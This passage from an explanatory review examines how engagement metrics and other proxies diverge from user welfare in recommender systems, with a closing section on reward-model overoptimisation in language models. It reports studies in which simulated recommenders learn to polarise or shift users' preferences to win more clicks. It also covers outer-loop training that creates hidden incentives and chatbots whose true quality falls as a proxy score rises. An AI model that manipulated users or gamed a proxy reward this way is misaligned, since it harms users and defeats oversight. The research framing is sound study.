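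Engagement and utility can also diverge when the user never acts on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best feed, it must be more moreish, hold her interest for longer with less valuable items, or both. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If *p* = 0, a best feed with *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.8 lasts five items and gives a utility of 2.5. A padded version with *v* = 1.2 and *q* = 0.9 lasts ten items, twice as long, but gives a utility of 2, a fifth less.

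Another of their theorems gives conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly optimal. No available content may be very moreish, and all of it must be about equally valuable. If *p* never exceeds α, and *v* always lies within β of some value $v_0$, the user loses at most

$$2\beta\,T^*+\frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

compared with the best feed, where $T^*$ is the average session length on that best feed.

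For example, let $v_0$ be 1.5 and let the best feed have sessions of five items and a utility of 2.5. If α and β are both 0.01, the loss is at most 0.115, or less than 5%. If both are 0.05, the loss could be as large as 0.58, or 23%, and most of that comes from β. Even small differences in value between items weaken the guarantee, and items in real feeds can differ widely. These figures are upper limits, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

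A platform can't observe *p* directly, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay. At *p* = 5/7 in the table, the user wanted five items and saw 7.5, and the difference is enough to calculate *p*. The researchers warn against simply minimising regretted time, because people who never visit regret nothing. They also suggest comparing session lengths with satisfaction surveys. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and very moreish, and the platform might help people to stop.

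### Tastes that engagement barely registers

A feed can be bad for welfare because the platform never learns what its users would love. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that shows two items at each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to every user. Niche items are worth −1 to most users but a large amount, (1 − *f*)/*f*, to the small fraction *f* who are fans, so a niche item's average value across all users is zero. Each item's value also varies randomly from visit to visit.

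Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by showing only popular items. They compare this with a policy that starts with one popular and one niche item, and switches to two popular items once the user's choices suggest that she isn't a fan. The discount factor in their results is the weight the platform gives to the next visit relative to the current one. At 0 only the current visit counts, and at 0.99 the next visit counts almost as much.

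| Discount factor | Change in engagement from exploring | Change in utility from exploring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

For a platform that expects many visits, exploring reduces engagement only slightly because it usually ends quickly. When a niche item takes one of the two places, the chance that a user who isn't a fan picks anything falls from 84% to 76%. But by the model's formulas, 91% of these users pass over the niche item on their first visit and never see another.

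Engagement also captures little of the benefit of discovering a user's real taste, because it counts every choice equally, whether the user is thrilled or mildly pleased. A fan who sees only popular items already picks one on 84% of her visits, so discovering her taste can raise her engagement by at most 16 percentage points, however much happier it makes her.

Besbes and colleagues calculate the 53.4% gain in average utility for the limit in which fans become vanishingly rare and their gains enormous. If one user in 1,000 were a fan, a niche item would be worth 999 to her, compared with 1 for a popular item. Average utility rises because she gains hugely, while the other 999 users lose a little on their first visit or two. A difference that large seems implausible for something like a podcast. Besbes and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a smoother spread of tastes and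 a platform that knows nothing about them in advance, when few enough people liked niche items. The direction of the result therefore seems more reliable than its size.

The always-popular feed doesn't harm anyone in this model. Its users get something they like but miss something they would have liked more. If surveyed, they might well say they were satisfied.

### Creators who respond to the ranking

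In both of these models the supply of content is fixed, but political parties told Facebook that they had adapted their posts to its ranking. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for recommendations and choose how much quality, *x*, and how much clickbait, *y*, to put into a post. In the simplest version:

- engagement is *x* + *y*
- the creator's cost is *x* + γ*y*, where γ is less than 1 because clickbait is cheaper than quality
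- the user's utility is *x* − *y*/*t* + *b*, where *t* is her tolerance for clickbait and *b* is the value of a post that nobody has put any effort into

The platform shows the user the most engaging post among those she would accept, meaning those with a utility of at least zero. A creator earns 1 for being shown.

Suppose that clickbait takes no effort to add (γ = 0) and that *t* and *b* are both 1. A creator who puts in 0.3 of quality can add 1.3 of clickbait before the user refuses the post. Anyone who adds less loses to a rival who adds more, so the user ends up with 0.3 − 1.3 + 1 = 0. If the platform instead picked at random from the acceptable posts, creators would gain nothing from quality or clickbait. They would add neither, and the user would get 1.

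Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendation if all users have the same tolerance, clickbait takes less effort to produce than quality, and *b* is positive. If *b* is zero or negative, users get nothing under either system. With two kinds of user, either system can leave users better off. In a version of the model that uses Kleinberg and colleagues' *p* and *q*, engagement ranking does better in an example where the two groups have similar tolerances, and worse in one where their tolerances are far apart.

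The result depends heavily on *b*. Random recommendation wins because posts that took no effort are already worth reading. That is plausible for a friend's holiday snaps but less so for documentaries, which take effort to make. The theorem also compares outcomes after creators have fully adapted, so it doesn't predict what would happen in the week after a platform switched off its ranking.

The model also bears on whether platforms should publish their ranking code. If users are alike, the average quality of what they consume rises when clickbait takes less effort to produce. Creators have to match their rivals' clickbait, and the less effort that takes, the more they have left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the code might improve quality, because creators would no longer need to work out what the ranking rewards. Garrabrant, by contrast, advised keeping the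 proxy secret from adversaries. But higher quality doesn't mean that users are better off. In the example where clickbait takes no effort, they get as much quality as they would from a platform that ranked by quality alone, but the clickbait cancels out its value to them.

In the model, platforms can also have a selfish reason to look beyond engagement, because ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement when users' tolerances vary enough. Under engagement ranking, each creator in the example aims at a narrow group of users and has little reason to invest in quality. If users are all alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking.

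The evidence for the model is thin. The model predicts that quality and clickbait will appear together, because creators need some quality to make the clickbait tolerable. Immorlica and colleagues tested this with survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. They used readers' ratings of how angry the author seemed to measure clickbait, and the number of likes to measure quality. The rank correlation was 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in newest-first feeds, and they found no significant correlation for non-political tweets in newest-first feeds. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, since people may like a tweet because it is angry.

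### Russell's claim that recommenders change their users

All these models take people's tastes as given. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks learns to change people's tastes as well as cater to them: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." In his account, people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

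zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes this passage and asks whether anyone has shown it to be happening. The post accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way. It doubts that the algorithms of the time did, because changing people is hard, and any benefit from doing so would be tiny compared with the benefit of showing them what they already click on. A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that people click on extreme content, so the algorithm shows them more of it, and they become more extreme as a result.

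Both explanations predict much the same feed and harm. Their predictions differ when the content that changes people is less popular today. The same commenter suggested offering an algorithm two items, one very likely to be clicked and the other less likely, but more polarising for those who do click. If Russell is right, a system might choose the second item to get more clicks later.

A system can learn to change what a user will click on later only if its training gives it credit for later clicks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has a 0.3 chance of clicking on item A each time she sees it. Item B has a chance of only 0.1, but seeing it once raises her chance of clicking on A to 0.5 from then on. Over ten recommendations, showing A every time produces 3 clicks on average, while showing B once and then A nine times produces 0.1 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.6. A system trained only on the next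 click, which engineers call myopic, will always show A. A system trained on the total clicks from all ten recommendations will show B first, provided it discovers the effect.

This is a serious objection to Russell's account of the feeds he was writing about, because many recommenders score each item by the predicted response to that item. Facebook's basic ranking formula works this way. When YouTube switched to watch time in 2012, it began to count later viewing too, but only up to the end of the visit. But Carroll, Dragan and colleagues report in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that platforms increasingly optimise long-term engagement, typically with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions. They cite work by YouTube and Meta.

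Myopia removes a system's incentive to change people, but the system can still change them. For example, a myopic system that shows someone angry videos because she clicks on them today may leave her angrier next year.

### Experiments on simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) presents a small simulation of the behaviour Russell described. A recommender shows a user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for every click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article of either other kind. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing right-wing articles makes a left-wing user more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%, and the reverse for right-wing users. They based this on research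 suggesting that exposure to the other side can polarise people.

The trained system learned a three-stage strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified the user's political side. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side. Few users clicked on these, but seeing them made users more polarised. In the second half, it recommended articles from the user's own side. It used the same strategy on users it had not been trained on, but not on centrists, because in this simulation no recommendation changed their tastes.

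Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender system "exploits" user tampering if it acts differently from how it would have learned to act if recommendations could not change users' preferences. This definition is useful because it compares behaviour, so nobody has to decide what the algorithm intended.

A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source, earned about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because their system kept learning the manipulative strategy even though a nearly harmless one did about as well. But the result also supports zdgroff's doubt. The algorithm they used is guaranteed to find the best strategy in a small enough world, however slight its advantage. On a real platform, with noisier data and far more choices, a slight advantage may be too hard to find.

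Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that keeping a system myopic is harder than it seems. In one test, an agent plays repeated rounds against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earns one point more in the next. A learner that trains only on the current round should defect every time, and ordinary learners did.

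They then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large enough groups, the learners often ended up cooperating, although none had trained on anything beyond the current round. Learners that happened to have cooperated before scored higher, so the outer loop copied them. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it continued to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time.

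Platforms seem to run their own outer loop when they test versions of a feed on users and keep the winner. If a version wins partly because it has changed its users, staff will keep it, even if its formula optimises only for the next click. This matters less when tests are short, because users' tastes have little time to change in a week or two.

Krueger and colleagues also tried their outer loop on a toy news recommender. Some change in users was built into the simulation, because seeing an article always made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate and made its users change faster, but it increased the change only in recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. The mix of users changed as well as their interests, and a recommender can become more accurate by driving away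 the people it predicts badly, even if nobody's interests change.

Carroll and colleagues tried to measure how much a recommender changes people's tastes. Their simulated users gradually adopt tastes that suit the available content, and some tastes make users' choices easier to predict. The table shows how much users valued the items they chose, judged by their tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

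| Recommender | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, but its users were watching content they would earlier have valued at about zero. The myopic system shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less far. Neither objective included a term for the change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still score well on ordinary engagement measures, as long as that person stayed engaged.

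The third system did best on the other two measures, as expected, since it was trained on them. Its engagement was 30% lower than the long-term system's, but only 8% lower than the myopic one's. The measures are open to dispute. Someone who comes to love opera has also moved away from her starting tastes, and few people would want software to prevent that. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to roughly approximate how tastes change naturally, and admit that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

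These simulations show that Russell's mechanism can work if users' tastes are easy enough to shift and shifting them raises the proxy metric. The researchers built both conditions into the simulated users, so the results can't establish whether either holds on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which manipulation would raise the metric, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

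### Evidence from working platforms

Experiments on real services easily show that recommenders change what people do. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one at the furniture retailer Wayfair, where 95% of customers saw the company's usual recommendations and 5% saw popular items. The usual recommendations led people to search, click and buy more. But a customer who buys a lamp because the site showed it to her may have wanted that kind of lamp all along. To support Russell, an experiment has to distinguish a new taste from one the customer already had.

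*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which a large short-video platform tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen group of users, the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to bed. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a reminder to take a break is an item with little value and little moreishness, so it should shorten sessions if the rest of the feed is very moreish.

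Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the reminders stopped. Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned from the reminders. Before the campaign, it had shown some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they liked them. Many users responded well to the celebrities in the reminders, and the recommender then showed them more related videos.

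On this reading, the system discovered tastes that people already had, much like the exploring policy of Besbes and colleagues. In their model, such a discovery is good for the user. Here, she may have enjoyed her evening more but slept worse, and we can't tell from longer use which mattered more. The platform added the reminders to improve welfare, but people's responses to them carried no information about that purpose, and the recommender used those responses as training data for engagement.

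The experiment is good evidence that a recommender can turn a brief change in what people see into a lasting change in what they do, but it is weak evidence for Russell's claim because the mechanism Luo and colleagues propose doesn't require anyone's preferences to change. In a more direct test, based on a suggestion in zdgroff's post, researchers would give one group a recommender and another group none, then place both in the same setting and check whether the first group had become easier to predict. zdgroff expected that such a study might find no effect, and thought a null result would be interesting only if the researchers had access to one of the algorithms Russell had in mind and as much data as such an algorithm normally has.

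## Experiments on feeds and well-being, 2018 to 2026

A model's conclusions depend on its assumptions about users. Field experiments need fewer assumptions, because researchers can change what people see, or pay them to leave a platform, and then ask how they feel. On average, leaving a platform makes people slightly happier. The large experiments that changed only the ranking of posts have found no effect on general well-being, though most could not have detected a small one.

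### Paying people to leave

In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues asked 2,844 American Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the midterm elections. They then had a random subset do so and checked that the accounts stayed deactivated. *The welfare effects of social media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports that the people who left spent less time online, including on other social media, and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, but their subjective well-being rose.

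Many of those who deactivated Facebook used it much less after the four weeks ended. The price they wanted for deactivating also fell by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual measures may overstate what users gain from the service. Perhaps people had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, or perhaps the break weakened a habit and made it worth less to them. Either way, they still wanted most of the original price, so they still valued Facebook.

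In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated how much social media use comes from poor self-control. When they paid people to cut down for a while, use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests a habit. Use also fell substantially when people could set limits on their own future screen time, which suggests that they had been using their phones more than they wanted to. The researchers combined these responses in an economic model and attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems. The estimate depends on the model, but it is a rough real-world counterpart to the impulsive viewing that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

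Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger deactivation experiment, conducted with Meta before the 2020 election, in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. It had more than 35,000 participants, according to Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being*. Some people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while a comparison group left for only the first week. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, people who left for six weeks improved relative to the comparison group by 0.060 of a standard deviation for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

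A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.060 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the population to just above 52% of it. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had left for six weeks would have the better score 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if leaving had no effect. Northeastern University says leaving Facebook had 15% of the effect of the average psychological intervention, and leaving Instagram had 22%. These figures seem to be swapped, since leaving Facebook had the larger effect.

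A small average can hide a large effect on a few people. If a tenth of users gained 0.6 of a standard deviation and everyone else gained nothing, the average would be 0.06. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. Exploratory results are more likely to be flukes than results that researchers set out to test. The main result is also weakened by the fact that participants knew whether they had left. Someone who has often read that social media is bad for her may expect to feel better without it, and report that she does.

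### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

How much money people would want in exchange for leaving a social media platform depends on whether their friends leave too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this among college students who used TikTok and Instagram, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. By the standard measure, which assumes everyone else keeps using the platforms, they made students better off. When the researchers also counted the harm to non-users, the estimated overall effect on welfare was negative.

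According to a 2023 working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues, large shares of active users of each platform it studied would prefer that platform not to exist. Suppose, with invented figures, that a student would want $50 to give up Instagram for a month while her friends kept using it, but would pay up to $10 for everyone to give it up together. She therefore uses the app every day, even though she would prefer it not to exist. Most of what she would lose by quitting alone is the jokes and invitations that her friends share there.

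This weakens the companies' argument that unhappy users leave. The student in the example would keep using the app for years, and a company would conclude from its retention figures that she was satisfied. But the sample consisted of college students, whose social lives may depend on these apps more than most people's do.

These experiments test the effect of leaving a whole service, but the claim about proxy metrics concerns the objective behind its ranking. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses messages, event invitations and adverts along with the ranked feed, and gains free time. Any improvement in their well-being might have been just as large if they had left a version of Facebook that showed the newest posts first. If leaving made no difference, the ranking could still be harmful, because the pleasure of hearing from friends could have offset the harm. To find out what optimising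 for engagement does, researchers have to change the ranking and keep the rest of the service the same.

### What engagement ranking selects

Smitha Milli and her colleagues spent two weeks in February 2023 collecting tweets for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit of Twitter. For each of 806 users, they took the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked timeline and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed each user these tweets in random order and asked about each one.

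Readers judged the people who wrote the engagement-ranked tweets to be angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and felt angrier themselves, by 0.27. For political tweets, the differences were 0.75 and 0.37. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the other political side and made readers feel worse about that side, by 0.17.

The researchers had predicted that engagement ranking would make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings partly by whether people come back. Readers did feel happier, by 0.12, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. So the ranking seems to increase strong feelings in general, with anger increasing the most. That may be why readers valued the political tweets it selected less than the newest political tweets.

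The researchers also built a third timeline from each user's own answers. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the timeline. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement timeline and made readers happier. Nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what users say they want can therefore make them happier and still ignore the interests of the people they enjoy seeing insulted. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a lot without readers seeing more from their own side.

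The audit had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them. A platform could search far more tweets for polite ones from the other side.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a wider gap between what young adults choose for themselves and what would maximise engagement. The researchers measured how far feeds that participants had arranged themselves overlapped with an engagement-maximising feed. The participants' feeds resembled it less than randomly ordered feeds did, so people tended to put near the top what the engagement ranking put lower down. Their feeds also contained about as much material from the other political side, so the narrowing in the Twitter audit may not be a general result of asking people what they want. But people arranging a feed for a researcher may choose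 the news they think they ought to read, and a longer trial would be needed to find out whether they would read it.

### Switching engagement ranking off and on

Anger felt while using Twitter may have no lasting effect. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months during the 2020 US election. It found no significant effect on political knowledge or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other one. Other experiments with Meta in the same period, which removed reshares from the feed or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, did not change polarisation either.

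The newest-first feed did show people more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Cunningham and colleagues put the increase in untrustworthy content at 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. They point out that the usual feeds already included quality scores as well as engagement predictions. The experiment therefore compared ranking by engagement and quality together with ranking by neither, and we can't tell from it what adding welfare to an engagement score would do.

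Turning a ranking off may also fail to undo the effects it has already had. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from the summer of 2023 that could detect this. The researchers paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About a quarter had been using the newest-first feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

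Switching the algorithmic feed on raised engagement by 0.14 of a standard deviation and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. Switching it off did not reverse the change in views. The researchers attribute this to people following conservative activists whom the algorithm promoted, and continuing to see their posts afterwards. Of the people who started on the newest-first feed, 11.7% of those who switched followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Unobserved differences between the people who originally chose each feed may also explain part of the asymmetry.

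If this explanation is right, the null results from Meta's newest-first experiment are weaker evidence that ranking has no political effect, because its participants had already used the algorithmic feed for years. Gauthier and colleagues note that effects on X may depend on its owner's preferences, so engagement may not be the only reason for the conservative shift they found.

Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a significant effect on affective polarisation or well-being. Dissatisfaction rose by 0.033 standard deviations among people who switched it on, but the published p-value implies a 95% range from a fall of about 0.03 to a rise of about 0.10. The upper end is larger than the benefit of leaving Facebook for six weeks. The estimate for switching the algorithm off is more precise, and makes an improvement of more than about 0.03 standard deviations unlikely.

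Sample size explains much of this uncertainty. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations requires about

$$n=\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group. Detecting an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook, 0.06, takes about 4,400 people per group. If ranking were responsible for a third of that effect, or 0.02, it would take about 39,000. Surveying people before the experiment as well as after it reduces these numbers, but Gauthier and colleagues had only 1,206 people in total who started on the newest-first feed.

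Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being, though it could have detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size. But it compared Facebook's earlier ranking with one based on "meaningful social interactions", and both rewarded engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that another internal study, of hiding "like" counts on Instagram, found 2% less negative social comparison but no change in general well-being. One platform told them that "a narrow scope works", meaning that reducing a specific harm, such as strangers contacting teenagers, is much easier than making people happier.

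### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can now change a feed's ranking without the platform's cooperation by using a browser extension that reorders posts as the page loads. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic statement, such as support for partisan violence, and the extension treated posts with at least four kinds as hostile. It left all feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, while two control groups kept their usual feeds.

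The 1,256 people who finished rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change relative to control | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The nearly equal and opposite effects are surprising, because the extension moved down an average of 85 hostile posts a day but added only 11. Perhaps the added posts were more noticeable. The margins of error are also wide enough that one effect could be several times the other. Seeing fewer hostile posts could have raised warmth by anything from 0.2 to 4.1 points.

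The groups did not differ significantly in the emotions participants reported when they looked back on the week. Piccardi and colleagues infer that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. On the view that a good life consists largely of good moments, a slightly angrier half-hour every day is a loss even if the person has forgotten it by the weekend, and surveys of life satisfaction can easily miss it.

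The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, visits, likes or reposts, and argue that any effect on engagement would be small, but their figures leave this uncertain. With fewer hostile posts, people liked 4.15% of the posts they saw instead of 4.96%, and reposted 0.46% instead of 0.74%. A platform would certainly care about falls of 16% and 38%, but with samples this small, they could have occurred by chance.

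### Five alternative rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique for much longer, on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers chose two of the alternatives themselves and the other three through a competition. Effects in the table are in standard deviations.

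| Ranking | Change to the feed | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No significant change in polarisation |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults and moral outrage | Polarisation −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of either party | User experience −0.064 |
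| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both sides to value | Less time on X |
| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible sources, up to 15% of the feed | Polarisation −0.044, user experience −0.068 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 points out of 100. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the fall reverses roughly two and a half years of growth. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

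Users' reported experience on the platforms fell slightly, by 0.038. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that news can be upsetting and that some alternatives replaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed with four attributes, a ranking that rewards friendlier politics has no built-in protection for users' enjoyment. The version that moved insults down reduced polarisation without a significant fall in user experience.

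Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If X's ranking had already been maximising active time, a change made for other reasons should have reduced it. Either X was optimising something else, or it was optimising active time so poorly that an outsider could improve both political outcomes and usage. The theorem on unmentioned attributes applies only when no such joint improvements remain, and on X some apparently did.

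The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones, so the same changes might have larger effects if platforms made them. Writers and politicians might also adapt to a new ranking that everybody used, as Polish and Spanish parties say they adapted to Facebook's. But people who install a researcher's extension and keep it may not be typical users. The extension was installed by 17,095 people, but the final survey received only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

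### The price of ranking by something else

Platforms have run longer experiments than academics can, and Cunningham and colleagues collected the public results. The results show that removing engagement predictions from ranking lowers user retention, while adding quality scores to those predictions can raise it.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook tries a largely newest-first feed (2018) | Time spent down 3% after 10 days | Still falling when the test ended |
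| Facebook and Instagram try newest-first feeds (2020) | | Time spent down 20% and 10% on average over three months |
| Twitter keeps some users on a newest-first feed from 2016 | | About 38% fewer tweets seen per day |
| Facebook removes some quality scores | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |

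When Facebook tested removing quality scores, the ones that mattered most were those against clickbait and pages full of adverts. People saw more posts at first but eventually used the site less. On YouTube, by contrast, watch time fell at first and then rose. After a test of one or two weeks, a team that judged only by engagement might have rejected YouTube's change and approved the removal of Facebook's scores. In these two cases, the apparent conflict between quality and engagement came largely from measuring engagement too soon.

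Surveys about particular posts have also improved what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to its "worth your time" question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 it predicted which posts people would dismiss with the X in the corner, and lowered those posts' scores. People then rated posts as worth their time 3.3% more often, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Cunningham and colleagues don't report what either change did to engagement. Several platforms told them that at least one of their survey models coincided with better long-term retention, but others did not, and the researchers knew of no clear public evidence of this.

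The gains from quality scores may also run out. Removing clickbait is an easy first step because it helps everyone except the people who write it. Workshop participants said that quality and engagement often conflict, most strongly for politics and health and for posts that spread through long chains of reshares. Improving the quality of those posts could reduce engagement more.

Most of this evidence concerns the quality or hostility of posts, or users' satisfaction with them, which are easier to build into a ranking than well-being. In *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, Stray and Hadfield (2023) described a Facebook experiment that comes closer to addressing well-being, with a feed that responds to participants' feedback over several months. Even that design would need tens of thousands of people to detect an effect on well-being a third as large as that of leaving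 Facebook.

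## How far a proxy can be pushed, 2022 to 2026

Researchers learn little about overoptimisation from experiments on real platforms, because welfare is so hard to measure that they rarely know when it has started to fall. In the laboratory, they can choose a true goal that a computer can calculate and measure it as a system optimises a proxy. Most of this work concerns language models, which developers optimise for predicted human approval.

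### Training on predicted approval

A reward model is trained to predict human judgements. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which one they prefer. The developers then train the model to score answers so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. The reward model can then score millions of answers, far more than people could compare.

Developers can use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the usual version, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, training also penalises the chatbot for drifting away from a reference copy of the original.

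The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the trained chatbot might give, take the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, then average over the answers it gives. If the original chatbot gave two replies equally often and the trained one always gives the first, that reply has become twice as likely, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-*n* sampling it is

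$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

### The gold score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of a human to choose the better answer in each pair. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of these choices, optimised a chatbot for a proxy's score, and measured how the gold score changed.

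The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed the formula

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where *R* is the improvement over the original chatbot and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. (For small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change, so its root behaves like a distance.) The number α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000, where it still held.

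With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Distance *d* | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Choosing from six answers gives three-quarters of the largest possible gain. The gain peaks at *d* = 2 and falls to zero at *d* = 4, even though the chatbot's proxy score there is the highest in the table.

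Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by the formula $R=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. It moved the chatbot much further from the original for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods.

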